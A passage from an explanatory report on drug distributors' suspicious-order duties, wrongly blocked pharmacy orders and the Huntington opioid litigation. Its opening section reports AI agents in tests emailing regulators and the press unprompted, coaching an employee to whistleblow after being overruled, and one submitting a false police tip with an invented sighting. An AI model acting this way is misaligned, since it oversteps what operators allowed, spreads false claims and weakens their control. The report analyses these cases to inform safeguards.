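In one simulation, the model worked as an information assistant at a drug company, with instructions to follow its conscience even when that conflicted with routine procedures. It found plans to hide 55 serious adverse events in a clinical trial. Before the user could intervene, it emailed the Food and Drug Administration and a government inspector general, and copied a securities regulator and a news organisation. It signed itself "Clinical Data Analyst" and offered to testify. Anthropic wrote that such reporting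 may be appropriate in principle but could misfire if the agent has incomplete or misleading information.

The company also searched its automated test conversations for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found 58 in 414 conversations with Claude Opus 4 (14%), compared with 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4. These counts include much more than reports to authorities. The rate in normal work should be far lower, because many of the tests were designed to provoke odd behaviour.

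Jeong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *AI Snitches Get Glitches*, tested ten newer models on 330 simulated scenarios in companies, schools and police forces. The agent received an ordinary task, such as summarising documents, and a contact list of managers, compliance staff, regulators and journalists. In one scenario, a company's emails and memos showed that it was playing down fires in its home batteries.

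Six of the ten models reported the user without being instructed to, and several did so in 3% to 30% of cases. After a few rounds of changes to the instructions, nearly every model would report in more than 75% of cases, which shows that the operator's wording strongly affects how often models report. The percentages don't measure how often agents contact the authorities about crimes, because the study also counts reports to a manager and some scenarios concern private matters such as a job search.

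The effects of that wording can be hard to predict. When Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred from its instructions that an employer was spying on its staff, it treated the monitoring as the misconduct and in several cases emailed outside regulators about it. An agent asked to watch how reviewers handle flags could likewise treat that monitoring as misconduct and report its operator.

An agent may act differently from one run to the next on the same task. *Why did my model do that?* describes a model asked to improve a fundraising email for a company in Myanmar. The company's files showed that its main client used the product to surveil and target the population. The model sometimes warned the investors in the email, sometimes refused the task and sometimes just polished the text. The public could not rely on such an agent to expose a company's wrongdoing, and even an honest company could face a surprise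 report.

Warnings to the user seem much more stable. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) tested four models on high-risk investment scenarios under four sets of operator instructions. The model warned the user about fraud in all 1,920 runs. Instructions that emphasised keeping the user engaged only made the warnings milder. The result may not carry over, because a user who is about to lose money has more reason to welcome a warning than a manager who is hiding orders. Still, it suggests that an operator can rely on an agent more to raise concerns in the conversation than to decide sensibly whom to email.

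An agent can also act through a person. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude raised a concern with company leaders, and a simulated chief executive reviewed the evidence and rejected it. Claude then helped an employee challenge the apparent cover-up and coached her on blowing the whistle. The lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, called this "clearly an example of AI out of control", even if the motives were ethical. Anthropic lists coaching a human proxy among the failures developers should learn to measure.

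Recruiting an employee to make the report seems less dangerous than the agent emailing a regulator itself, because the employee can draw on her own knowledge and decide for herself. But she may not realise how selectively the agent has presented the evidence, and blocking the agent's outgoing email would not stop it from recruiting her. An operator could reasonably let its agent tell employees about the DEA's tip line and the company's hotline if they ask, but forbid it to recruit anyone.

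### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a form for tips. The model filled in the form, but it was not trying to expose wrongdoing.

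Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

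The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), the police did not know about it until Anthropic notified them 81 days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

An order-handling agent could make a similar mistake if someone asked it to test the DEA's reporting page. A report about a real pharmacy from a registered distributor would look much more credible than an anonymous tip, so the operator should not give the agent the DEA login. Separate software can file the report after confirming that the order exists and is on hold, and test systems should have no connection to the real form.

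### What developers tell their models

The two developers with the best-known published rules both tell their models not to report on their own initiative. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says it could in principle be right for Claude to report severe misconduct to an outside party after exhausting other options, but asks Claude to basically rule this out for now. It gives three reasons: Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has not set up support for the practice. Claude may instead raise its concerns, ask for authorisation or decline to take part.

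The October version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) takes a similar position on different grounds. It says that a model should not adopt goals of its own, such as enforcing laws or morality through whistleblowing. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should carefully control their real-world side effects when instructions leave details open.

Neither position prevents a distributor from authorising an agent to file the reports the law requires. Anthropic's reasons could change as models improve and authorities learn to handle their reports, while OpenAI's rule would still apply to a model with perfect judgement. Both documents describe how the developer wants its models to behave, but a model may not always comply, so an operator should test its agent with planted evidence and restrict whom it can contact.

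### Reports that managers can't bury

An operator can deal with much of the problem at Masters and Rochester without giving its agent any discretion to contact outsiders. It can authorise the software to file overdue reports automatically, send unresolved concerns to a board committee as well as the compliance chief, and keep a log that managers can't edit. If a DEA inspector can see that log, a company that held 8,300 orders and filed four reports will have to explain why it filed so few.

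A dishonest operator will not set this up voluntarily, so the argument for whistleblowing agents remains. But a regulator could require it of every distributor, which would be more reliable than hoping each company's agent will take the risk of reporting and be right. Pooled sales data would also help, because competitors and the states could notice a pharmacy that a distributor had chosen to ignore.

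An agent can also refuse to take part. If it declined to write a false note like those Rochester's employees wrote, and the shipping software would not release the order without a note, a manager would have to override the hold under their own name.

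## Legitimate orders wrongly blocked

Most of the safeguards described so far make it easier to stop an order, and some of the orders they stop will be legitimate. After the three large distributors began applying the 2022 settlement's stricter limits on 1 July that year, pharmacists soon complained that they couldn't get medicines for patients with valid prescriptions.

In March 2023 the New York Times reported that distributors had cancelled tens of thousands of orders. According to a summary by NCJA, an association of criminal justice officials, pharmacists could previously get medicines beyond their limits by explaining a surge in demand, but distributors now cut them off without notice. Some of the cancelled orders probably came from pharmacies that were diverting drugs, so we can't count them all as mistakes.

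Masters had accepted Tru-Valu's explanation without checking it, so there was good reason to end the old practice. But AmerisourceBergen did more than ask for better explanations. According to its customer page, *Injunctive Relief*, it replaced staff review, which could approve flagged orders, with automatic cancellation.

### Pharmacies and patients

*Secret limits to stop 'suspicious' Xanax and Adderall orders* (Swetlitz, 2023) describes two pharmacists who lost supplies from Cardinal. Richard Glotzer, in Millwood, New York, received about 3,700 pills for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in January 2023 and 100 in February, and had received no more by 23 March. Benjamin Jolley, in Salt Lake City, reached his limit for fentanyl lozenges. This prompted a review, and Cardinal stopped sending him any controlled drugs. He had to turn away hundreds of patients with prescriptions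 for ADHD, cancer pain and other conditions.

In Pharmacy Times, Curtis Haas, director of pharmacy at the University of Rochester Medical Center in New York, described what happened when the centre's main outpatient pharmacy reached its limit for clobazam, a sedative used mostly for hard-to-treat epilepsy, often in children. Staff had to warn parents that they might not get the drug. They later learned that neurologists had been sending patients to the centre because other local pharmacies had already reached their limits. The distributors advised referring patients to another pharmacy.

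When one pharmacy loses its supply, others can be pushed over their limits even if every patient is genuine. Suppose five pharmacies in a town each need 1,000 tablets a month and each has a limit of 1,200. If one loses its supply and its patients divide evenly among the rest, each of the other four will need 1,250 tablets and exceed its limit. Their distributors will then report all four, although they have only taken in another pharmacy's patients.

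An order-handling agent could check for this, because its operator knows which customers it has blocked. But the explanation won't always be innocent. If the neighbour lost its supply for diverting drugs, its illegal buyers may have moved too.

The New York Times also found that students with Adderall prescriptions and rural patients who travel far for care were affected, according to Partnership to End Addiction (2023). Hospice providers that rely on local pharmacies had trouble as well. AmerisourceBergen exempts "closed-door" pharmacies, which serve hospices or long-term care homes rather than the public. Because the exemption depends on the type of pharmacy rather than the patient's need, it doesn't help hospice patients who use an ordinary local pharmacy.

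The limits may even have changed what doctors prescribe. In a letter to California's pharmacy board from a pain patients' group, Goddard (2025) quotes a Kaiser Permanente doctor who attributed rigid rules on opioid doses partly to pressure from companies that might stop supplying pharmacies. The settlement doesn't regulate how much doctors prescribe, and one letter isn't enough to establish how much the settlement influenced Kaiser's policy.

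Some pharmacists found ways around the limits. Matt Weisser, a pharmacist near Seattle, sometimes bought fewer pain pills at double the strength for patients to cut in half. Haas explains that this works because the limits count doses regardless of strength, and warns that the practice is dangerous for patients. Counting doses is also a poor way to prevent diversion, since a corrupt pharmacy can obtain twice as much of a drug by ordering stronger tablets. A limit on total milligrams would remove the incentive to do so.

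### Limits, shortages and caution

A patient who can't get a medicine may blame a distributor's limit when the cause is something else.

| Cause | Who controls it | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Distributor's limit | The distributor | One pharmacy can't buy a drug that the distributor has in stock |
| Shortage | Mainly manufacturers | Many customers of the same distributor go short |
| Production quota | The DEA, which caps yearly output of the most tightly controlled drugs | Manufacturers can't make more without a larger quota |
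| Pharmacist's caution | The pharmacy | The pharmacy turns patients away without placing an order |
| Insurance | The insurer | The pharmacy has the drug, but the insurer won't pay |

These causes can overlap. ADHD drugs were already scarce when Glotzer lost his supply, but he couldn't order them from Cardinal even when it had them in stock, so his limit was at least part of the problem. The limits can also make pharmacists cautious. California Healthline reported that some pharmacies had become hesitant to fill prescriptions for new patients.

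The best evidence concerns buprenorphine, an opioid that reduces craving and withdrawal in people addicted to stronger opioids. Production quotas don't apply to it directly, which removes one possible cause of unfilled orders. Varisco, Thornton and colleagues (2025) report in *Addressing wholesale distributor barriers to buprenorphine access* that treatment with this type of drug cuts patients' risk of death by more than half, and that interruptions of even two weeks or less raise the risk again.

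Varisco and colleagues held focus groups and interviews with 46 pharmacists in Texas, California and West Virginia. Distributors' limits came up in every session, with little prompting. One pharmacist described a shop beside an addiction clinic that ran out of its allowance with two weeks left in the ordering period. Others rationed their stock, favouring regular customers with conditions such as cancer over addiction patients from out of town. This is good evidence that limits interrupted treatment at some pharmacies, but the researchers did not choose the pharmacists at random, so we can't use it to estimate how often this happened.

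Hendy, Hill and colleagues (2025) surveyed 601 patients in five states for *Pharmacy Barriers to Receiving Buprenorphine Among Patients Undergoing Telemedicine Addiction Treatment*. In the previous year, 192 of them (32%) had gone without buprenorphine because they couldn't fill a prescription, and about a quarter of those had missed at least a week. But only 15 patients (2.5%) reported that the pharmacy couldn't order the drug because it had reached a limit or the drug was on backorder.

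The most common problem, which 90 patients reported, was that the pharmacy first had to order the drug. Some of those pharmacies may have kept little in stock to stay under a limit, but patients would have no way to know. The survey therefore can't show whether limits caused almost none of the problems or more than half of them. Only a third of the invited patients responded, and several of the researchers worked for Workit Health, a telemedicine company. Rural patients reported problems about as often as others (25% against 30%), though they may have to drive much farther to the next pharmacy.

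The Congressional Research Service's *National Opioid Litigation* (2025) mentions reports that the limits made some pharmacies hesitant to order buprenorphine, but it does not measure the effect. The distributors could, since they know which order lines they cancelled and which of those drugs they had in stock.

### Who is responsible for the limits?

The DEA wrote in January 2023 guidance that neither federal law nor its own regulations limit how much of a controlled drug a pharmacy may order, or require distributors to set thresholds. Each company decides whether to have them and how high they should be. The DEA (2026) repeated this in a letter signed in December 2025 and added, as background, that the 2022 settlement required the three largest distributors to create thresholds.

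This is correct, but it understates the agency's influence. Distributors must still identify orders of unusual size or risk losing their registration, and a numerical limit is an obvious way to identify them. In March 2024 the DEA and the health department asked distributors to examine their thresholds carefully so that patients could get buprenorphine "without undue delay", but they did not say what threshold would be safe from enforcement.

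The distributors' trade association, the Healthcare Distribution Alliance (2024), counters that companies raise the limits for good reasons, such as an increase in patients, and that they had not reported more requests to change buprenorphine limits. It adds that each drug family has its own limit, and that exceeding one wouldn't necessarily stop a pharmacy from buying other controlled drugs. Pharmacists told Varisco and colleagues that it often did. Both accounts could be true if exceeding one limit prompts a review of the whole pharmacy, as happened to Jolley.

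The states argue that the settlement was meant to end the distributors' practices that had flooded the country with painkillers, and that it lets the companies raise a limit after investigating. Pete Weinberger, a lawyer for the plaintiffs in the national litigation, said the distributors had "updated and improved" their monitoring.

In the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy's *Report of the Task Force to Review Increasing Access to Medications* (2025), a task force of state pharmacy regulators accepted that the settlement was flexible but found that many distributors applied it rigidly. Members describe the distributors as a "pseudo-regulatory agency" that acts without due process. Distributors have reason to be rigid because the settlement's outside monitor checks over-limit orders that shipped anyway. They have to defend any exception they make, but are less likely to face questions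 for refusing a legitimate order.

### Why these mistakes stay hidden

A distributor that wrongly blocks an order loses a sale and perhaps a customer, but the patient bears most of the harm. The patient knows only that the pharmacy doesn't have the medicine. Many pharmacists don't know who is responsible either. The task force found that they often blame the DEA or state boards for limits that distributors set, so complaints go to people who can't change the decision.

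If software cancels an order line and reports it, the distributor's records list it as a suspicious order that the company stopped, whether it was legitimate or bound for diversion. Nobody has to find out which it was, and AmerisourceBergen tells customers that it can't see what regulators do with its reports. An agent trained on such records would learn that every block was correct.

Some of the harm never produces a blocked order, because a pharmacy that fears reaching its limit may refuse a patient and order nothing. Varisco and colleagues point out that no system collects data on how often pharmacies exceed their limits. Distributors argue that requests to change buprenorphine limits haven't increased. This is some evidence against a very large problem, but pharmacies that ration their stock to avoid a limit have less reason to ask for a higher one, which weakens the argument.

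### The review open to pharmacies

A blocked pharmacy can ask its distributor to review the limit and submit dispensing data to support the request. AmerisourceBergen generally won't consider a review for customers with a "relatively small number" of cancelled order lines. This saves staff time, but a single cancelled line may be for the only clobazam a child can get.

The review is also slow. Haas describes several weeks of correspondence before the distributor raised one limit, then more rounds of the same process, and finally a demand for an outside audit. Some pharmacists told Varisco and colleagues that they waited four weeks or more before they could buy controlled drugs again. A shorter interruption than that is known to be dangerous for buprenorphine patients.

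Reviewers may also ask for the wrong evidence. When Haas's hospital opened a surgery centre in early 2023, its wholesaler refused to ship midazolam, fentanyl and propofol, which the centre needed for anaesthesia. The wholesaler then asked for prescription data, although the centre logged its use of these drugs in anaesthesia records. Haas thought the people handling the requests knew little about patient care.

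### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Recent changes have mostly made it easier to prescribe or deliver addiction medicines, not to order them from a distributor. A law of 1 December 2025 supports training for pharmacists who prescribe buprenorphine, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Law expands pharmacists’ role in opioid treatment*. A DEA rule that took effect on 9 July 2026 removed federal caps on how many patients a practitioner may treat, according to PolicyRisk's *DEA Eases Rules for Opioid Recovery Medications* (2026). It also lets pharmacies deliver certain addiction drugs to the practitioner who will administer them. If these changes lead to more prescriptions while distributors' order limits stay the same, more pharmacies will exceed those limits.

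The pharmacy regulators' task force recommended more direct remedies, including a faster review for buprenorphine limits, an online form for requesting increases, and talks with state attorneys general about changing the settlement. No such change appears to be public. The task force also suggested considering whether to exempt buprenorphine from suspicious order reporting. A Senate bill to exempt it temporarily went to committee in September 2024 and got no further in that Congress, according to CongressDocket's *BUPE for Recovery Act* (2024).

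There is a strong case for treating buprenorphine differently. *Role of pharmacists in medications for addiction treatment*, a policy statement, notes that the drug made up about 1% of drugs identified in forensic laboratory reports in 2022, and that people who use diverted buprenorphine often can't get treatment. If, to use invented numbers again, wrongly refusing an order does 60 units of harm and missing diversion does 20, then under the earlier decision rule a company should refuse only when diversion is more than 75% likely, up from 20% in the previous example. The same refusal threshold therefore shouldn't apply to every drug.

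This argument is a stronger case for shipping more orders than for ending reports. A distributor could report a doubtful buprenorphine order and still ship it, if the law and the settlement allowed that. However, in a May 2024 letter that Goddard (2024) sent to California's pharmacy board, the American Medical Association and three other professional groups argued that fear of being reported is itself keeping pharmacies from ordering enough. Reporting without blocking would therefore help only if the DEA convinced pharmacists that one report would not put them under investigation. DEA representatives took a step toward this when they told the task force that the agency concentrates on blatant criminals.

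### What an agent owes the customers it blocks

An operator whose agent blocks orders should tell customers when an order is blocked and why, have a person review it quickly, and provide an emergency supply where necessary. It should also count the orders it blocks by mistake. The usual objection, that explanations help dishonest customers, is much more convincing against some of these measures than others.

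The agent should immediately tell the pharmacy which drug it has blocked and whether the rest of the order will ship. This is unlikely to help a diverter, who would find out anyway when the delivery arrived. AmerisourceBergen marks cancelled lines "Rejected due to OMP", which helps only if the pharmacist knows the abbreviation. A better notice would include a plain sentence that the pharmacist could show the patient, naming the company that refused the order.

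Advance warning is riskier, as it was when distributors notified customers who were near their limits. The experts in Varisco and colleagues' paper first recommended written notice before a distributor restricted buprenorphine, but reviewers dropped the idea as infeasible under the settlement. An operator not bound by the settlement could still give a few days' notice before closing an account, unless it has evidence of diversion. It should cap purchases during those days at the customer's usual daily amount to prevent stockpiling.

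The agent can give a customer the reason for blocking an order without revealing the threshold. It can say that the order was unusually large, or that it needs the customer's dispensing data for October. A message such as "Your order exceeded 10,000 tablets in 30 days" would show a diverter how to split the next order to stay under the limit.

Giving reasons for a blocked order can also cause trouble with honest customers. The settlement's red flags are public, and the task force heard that pharmacies respond by refusing cash, turning away distant patients, or adding other products to their orders to lower the ratio of controlled to non-controlled drugs. This hurts patients and makes the red flags less informative. The agent should therefore ask for evidence that explains a high share of cash payments, and never suggest a share that would pass. The task force also proposed that distributors'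 reports to state regulators give details specific to the order instead of just stating "unusual size". A company that can write such a report can also prepare a less detailed version for the customer.

When an order is blocked, the agent can gather the dispensing data, check whether nearby pharmacies have lost supplies and prepare a summary within minutes. A person who understands how patients use the drug and has the authority to release the order should then decide. The operator should rank cases by how soon patients will run out, and should let customers appeal a single order. Dishonest customers will appeal too, but they will have to supply records that the reviewer can check, so an appeal may expose them.

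If patients can't wait for the review and a prescriber has confirmed the need, the agent should ask for a small emergency supply, like the one suggested earlier for the hospice. A diverter could exploit this only by getting a prescriber to vouch for false patients, and would gain little each time. The three large distributors would need to comply with their settlement when providing this supply, perhaps by using the emergency criteria it lets their heads of compliance approve.

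To estimate how many legitimate orders it blocks, the operator should investigate a random sample of blocked orders as thoroughly as it would investigate a released one. Counting successful appeals isn't enough, because many customers won't appeal. If the operator blocks 10,000 orders a year, samples 200 and finds that 150 were legitimate, it can estimate that about 7,500 blocks were wrong, give or take roughly 600. It could publish that total without revealing anything to diverters about their own limits.

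The operator should also record how long each wrongful block lasted and which drug it involved. Otherwise, a two-hour delay to an order of sleeping pills would count the same as a month without clobazam. It should publish these figures beside its estimate of diverted orders that got through. An operator that measures only the diverted orders will keep lowering its limits, because its figures won't show the harm from blocking legitimate orders.

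## Who is responsible for missed and mistaken flags

A distributor that ships a flagged order without checking or reporting it breaks the law, even if every tablet goes to a cancer patient and no one is harmed. A distributor can also contribute to an overdose without breaking the law, for example by properly investigating and then shipping an order that a well-hidden criminal later resells. Whether anyone deserves blame depends on what they knew and what they had the power to do.

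The DEA can take away a distributor's registration by showing only that the company failed in its duties. A county that wants the company to pay for an epidemic must also show that the failure caused the harm. This is a large part of why the big distributors have paid the federal government penalties but have so far owed Cabell County nothing.

### Penalties for missed flags

The DEA revoked Masters' registration without having to trace any tablet to an illegal buyer. In May 2023 it ordered the revocation of the registration of Morris & Dickson, a Louisiana wholesaler that had shipped about 12,000 unusually large orders and reported three. An administrative law judge had recommended this in 2019, but the company kept trading for almost four years while the agency decided. The company reached a settlement in 2024 and stayed in business.

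McKesson paid $13.25 million in 2008 for failing to report suspicious orders, and $150 million in 2017 for doing it again. The second settlement also suspended the company's sales of controlled drugs from centres in Colorado, Ohio, Michigan and Florida, according to Gregory in *McKesson settles ‘suspicious’ pharmacy orders case for $150 million*. Between 2008 and 2013, McKesson's Colorado facilities had shipped 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs and reported 16 of them as suspicious.

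McKesson's Colorado centre filed one report per 100,000 orders, which doesn't prove much by itself because most of those orders were presumably ordinary. But about 0.55% of orders at Rochester Drug Cooperative exceeded a limit, and at that rate McKesson would have had almost 9,000 to examine. The Colorado centre also kept raising limits as customers approached them, so many orders that deserved a flag would never have received one.

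The largest sum comes from the 2022 national settlement, in which the three big distributors agreed to pay up to $21 billion. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that communities in West Virginia stayed out because they hoped to recover more by suing. In December 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice brought its civil suit against AmerisourceBergen, which alleges 45-second reviews. A federal judge refused to dismiss the whole case in November 2023.

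Since 2018, an opioid distributor that fails to report suspicious orders has faced a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation, before adjustments for inflation. Rochester admitted it should have reported 2,000 orders, and it paid $20 million. At the higher rate it could have paid $200 million for those orders, but the increase came too late to apply to them.

### The Huntington case

Huntington and Cabell County sued in state court in 2017. The distributors had the cases moved to federal court, where a judicial panel chose them as test cases for thousands of similar claims and told both sides to simplify. The local governments dropped every claim except public nuisance, which in West Virginia means an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, such as public health. Keenan explains that to win, they had to show that the distributors acted unreasonably, that this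 conduct was a proximate (legally sufficient) cause of the harm, and that a court could order a remedy for it.

Judge Faber heard 70 witnesses over ten weeks in 2021. The plaintiffs asked for about $2.5 billion, roughly $25,000 per county resident, to fund 15 years of prevention, treatment and recovery programmes. Their lawyer Paul Farrell argued that the companies had sent a "tsunami" of pills into the community, according to Connecticut Public (2022). On 4 July 2022, almost a year after closing arguments, Faber ruled for the distributors on every issue. The Fourth Circuit disagreed in October 2025.

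| Issue | Faber in 2022 | Fourth Circuit in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Can distributing opioids be a public nuisance in West Virginia? | No | Yes, if it unreasonably harms the public |
| Did the distributors act unreasonably? | No, because they substantially complied with the law | Faber must decide again, because he misread their duties |
| Did they cause the harm? | No, because doctors, pharmacists and people who diverted the drugs came in between | Faber must decide again, and ask whether the distributors could foresee what those people did |
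| Can a court make them pay for treatment programmes? | No | Yes, though the judge may cut the plan |

On the first issue, Faber worried that people could sue over any product with a known risk, however much good it did. Keenan replied that product liability compensates the individuals a product injures, while public nuisance repairs harm to a community, including people who never used the product. This distinction doesn't limit public nuisance claims. In practice the other requirements have to provide the limit, since it would be hard to call a brewery unreasonable if it obeys the law and sells to licensed shops.

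Other courts have split on this. Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar claim against opioid manufacturers in 2021, and Ohio's held in 2024 that a state statute had abolished such claims. In 2024, the Fourth Circuit asked West Virginia's Supreme Court to settle the question for that state. The state court declined the next year because the answer depended on disputed facts, although two of its five judges would have said yes. The Fourth Circuit then had to predict what the state court would have decided.

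In the 2025 decision, Keenan vacated Faber's finding that the distributors had complied with the law, and told him to decide the issue again under the correct reading of the duty, which applies to each order. She also told him to consider how often the companies had raised customers' limits, which he had mostly left out of his first opinion. Press accounts sometimes describe the decision as a finding that the distributors broke the law, but Keenan left that question to Faber.

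The two sides then disagreed about how much remained to be decided. In January 2026 the distributors argued that the appeal had left Faber's findings of fact and judgements about witnesses untouched, according to *Parties Debate State Of Public Nuisance Opioid Case After Remand* (Mealey's, 2026). At a hearing in May, Farrell told Faber that the judge had reached those findings by applying the wrong standard. AmerisourceBergen's lawyer Robert Nicholas called the plaintiffs' evidence "paltry" and said that high prescribing was not evidence of wrongdoing.

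In November 2026 Faber ruled for the distributors again, in a 243-page opinion. *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors* (Jenkins, 2026) dates the ruling to November 18, while *Cabell lawyers didn’t prove opioid flood was a ‘public nuisance,’ judge rules* (Beck, 2026) dates it to November 19. Faber wrote that the plaintiffs' theory was essentially that the volume of opioids was unreasonable in itself. He asked how it could be unreasonable to fill bulk orders for drugs that doctors had prescribed in good faith. He found that overprescribing, "and not illegal prescribing", had driven the volume, and that there was no competent evidence that the drugs came in through illegal prescribing. Farrell told Jenkins that the plaintiffs were disappointed but not surprised, and that they planned to appeal.

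### The distributors' best case

Doctors decided how many opioids people in Cabell County would receive. From the 1990s the medical profession told them to take pain more seriously, and most of them responded in good faith by prescribing more. Faber found no evidence that the distributors helped change that standard of care, and Keenan did not overturn this finding. Pharmacies then sent the distributors bulk orders for what they needed to fill the prescriptions, without naming patients or doctors.

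The distributors also did much of what the law expects. They checked new customers, visited existing ones and hired large compliance teams. Each presented its monitoring programme to the DEA, which did not object to the design. The DEA had far more power than any distributor, since it could suspend a pharmacy's registration and capped the yearly production of the same drugs. If the supply was obviously excessive, the DEA was better placed than the distributors to know it.

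The claim about the DEA is the weakest part of this case. An agency that doesn't object to a design has not approved how employees will use it, and the plaintiffs' main complaints were about use. Rannazzisi had also warned the companies in 2007 not to read earlier communications as approval. The DEA's silence is still relevant to blame, because a compliance manager who showed regulators a formula and heard no complaint had some reason to think it was acceptable.

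Distributors never saw prescriptions, but they had access to dispensing data that would have revealed the most extreme prescribers. Keenan notes that the distributors did not dispute this.

### The local governments' best case

The local governments argue that each company in the chain has its own duty, so a distributor can't meet its duty by pointing to the doctor's. Congress built the system with several checkpoints because it expected some of them to fail. The later checkpoints are useless if the people at each one may assume that the previous one worked.

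They can also point to the raised limits, which don't depend on the total volume. McKesson apparently raised one pharmacy's limit by about 30% because the pharmacy was aggressively marketing its opioid business. It was marketing to the owner of a pain clinic and to doctors including Philip Fisher, who later lost his licence. McKesson knew why the business was growing, and the reason was a warning sign. After the increase, the larger orders would no longer exceed the limit.

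This evidence best answers the question in Faber's new ruling. Even if doctors wrote every prescription in good faith, a distributor had to report an order that was unusual for the pharmacy, and raising the limit without a proper check could keep such an order from being reported. The passages Jenkins quotes concern volume and prescribing, so an appeal may depend on how well the rest of the opinion addresses the limits, as the Fourth Circuit had instructed.

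But the raised limits are much stronger evidence about whether distributors met their duty than about how much harm resulted. McKesson's higher limit doesn't show how many of the extra pills people diverted.

### Causation along the chain

| Party | What it could see | What it could stop | Its main excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | The patient | A prescription | Followed the standard of care |
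| Pharmacy | Its own patients and prescriptions | A sale to one patient | A licensed doctor had prescribed the drug |
| Distributor | A pharmacy's orders, and its dispensing data on request | A whole order | Never saw patients, and doctors set the demand |
| DEA | Shipments from every company, often late | A company's right to trade | Too few staff, and few reports from companies |

Faber treated the doctors, the pharmacists and the people who diverted the drugs as intervening causes that broke the causal link between the distributors' conduct and the harm. Under West Virginia law, as Keenan describes it, a later act breaks that link only if it was the sole cause of the harm and operated independently of the earlier failure. The defendant has to prove this, and an act that the defendant could reasonably foresee doesn't qualify. The monitoring rules exist to catch diversion by a few bad doctors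 and pharmacies, so a distributor can hardly call it unforeseeable.

That answers the claim that distributors could not be a cause, but it is harder to show that they were. If AmerisourceBergen had refused a pharmacy's order in 2009, the pharmacy could have gone to Cardinal, and if Cardinal refused, to McKesson. Each company can say that its refusal would have changed nothing, and each may be right, even though together they supplied most of the county's pills. The law partly avoids this result by accepting that one injury can have several proximate causes. But West Virginia courts also ask whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and the two ideas conflict when another seller would have filled any order the defendant refused.

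The plaintiffs have a stronger argument that distributors should have refused suspicious orders than that they should have reported them, because a shipment is more directly connected to the harm than a missing report. A report could have prevented an overdose only if it reached an investigator, and the DEA was losing most of the reports it received.

Missing records can also make a distributor easy to punish for breaching its duty but hard to sue for the consequences. When Masters had no note of a phone call, the DEA treated the gap as evidence that nobody had called. In a nuisance case, though, the plaintiff has to prove what happened to the pills, and a distributor that never investigated an order has no file showing that the customer was diverting drugs. When a company skipped a required investigation, courts could presume that the investigation would have found a problem unless the company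 proves otherwise. That would be harsh on a company that made one mistake, so the presumption makes more sense for a pattern of skipped investigations.

The evidence described here strongly supports the claim that the distributors often failed in their duties. It offers some support, though much weaker, for the claim that those failures caused a particular share of the county's addiction, and nobody has shown what that share would be.

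Other courts and juries have seen similar evidence differently. Three days before Faber's first ruling, a panel of West Virginia state judges refused to rule for the distributors without a trial in cases brought by the state's cities and counties. The panel held that the plaintiffs had several kinds of proof, each enough to put causation in dispute (West Virginia Judiciary, 2022). The parties mostly settled, so no court weighed that proof.

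Baltimore took McKesson and AmerisourceBergen to trial for public nuisance. Baltimore City Circuit Court's *MCC Baltimore v. Purdue Pharma L.P. Memo Opinion Abatement* (2025) describes how a jury decided liability and damages in the autumn of 2024 and left the judge to decide the cost of repairing the nuisance. The jury awarded the city $266 million, which the judge later cut to about $52 million. The case shows that the distributors' defence can fail before a different factfinder, but it doesn't show that Faber was wrong, because Maryland law and the local facts differ from West Virginia's.

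### Who answers for a mistaken flag?

Nobody is held responsible for most wrongly blocked orders. The patient has no contract with the distributor and may not know its name. The pharmacy has a contract, but the distributor has usually reserved the right to refuse orders for legal reasons. In the cases described here, no regulator has fined a distributor for blocking too many legitimate orders.

Suppose a distributor makes $200 on an order and the penalty for wrongly shipping it is $100,000. If the chance of having to pay is 0.1%, the expected penalty is $100 and the company gains by shipping. If the chance rises to 1%, the expected penalty is $1,000 and the company does better by refusing. The order is the same in both cases, and neither calculation includes the harm to a patient who goes without medicine. This may help explain why some distributors moved so quickly from reporting almost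 nothing to cancelling orders automatically.

AmerisourceBergen has described distributors as walking a tightrope between providing medicines and preventing diversion, according to Legal Newsline. That is too generous to the company's past, because until the lawsuits a distributor could ship suspicious orders for years before anyone noticed. Since the settlement, the law has punished distributors heavily for shipping suspicious orders but hardly at all for blocking legitimate ones.

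Drug distributors have some legal protection when they report suspicious orders, but it is less complete than the protection banks have. A federal statute protects banks from civil suits over the suspicious transactions they report. Section 832, which requires distributors to report suspicious orders, includes no such protection, so distributors have to rely on general law. US courts usually protect an honest report to the authorities from a defamation claim, but that protection can fail if the person reporting knew the accusation was false.

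Employees who refuse to release an order depend partly on company policy to protect them from retaliation. *Injunctive Relief* requires the three distributors to review their non-retaliation rules and change them where necessary. A compliance worker who loses their job for holding a large customer's order may need further protection, such as a right to sue.

The 2022 settlement also shields decisions that a distributor makes in good faith and documents. Without such a clause, an honest reviewer would fear being second-guessed for releasing an order that looked legitimate, and would refuse anything doubtful. But the settlement binds only the companies and governments that signed it, so the clause can't stop the DEA from acting over the same order. It also doesn't give a blocked patient anyone to complain to.

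Masters' employees documented their reasons for releasing orders, but some of those reasons were false. A good-faith clause is therefore worth having only if it requires the file to contain the evidence the reviewer relied on. The clause should protect a decision to ship as fully as a decision to refuse, because otherwise it adds to the pressure to block orders.

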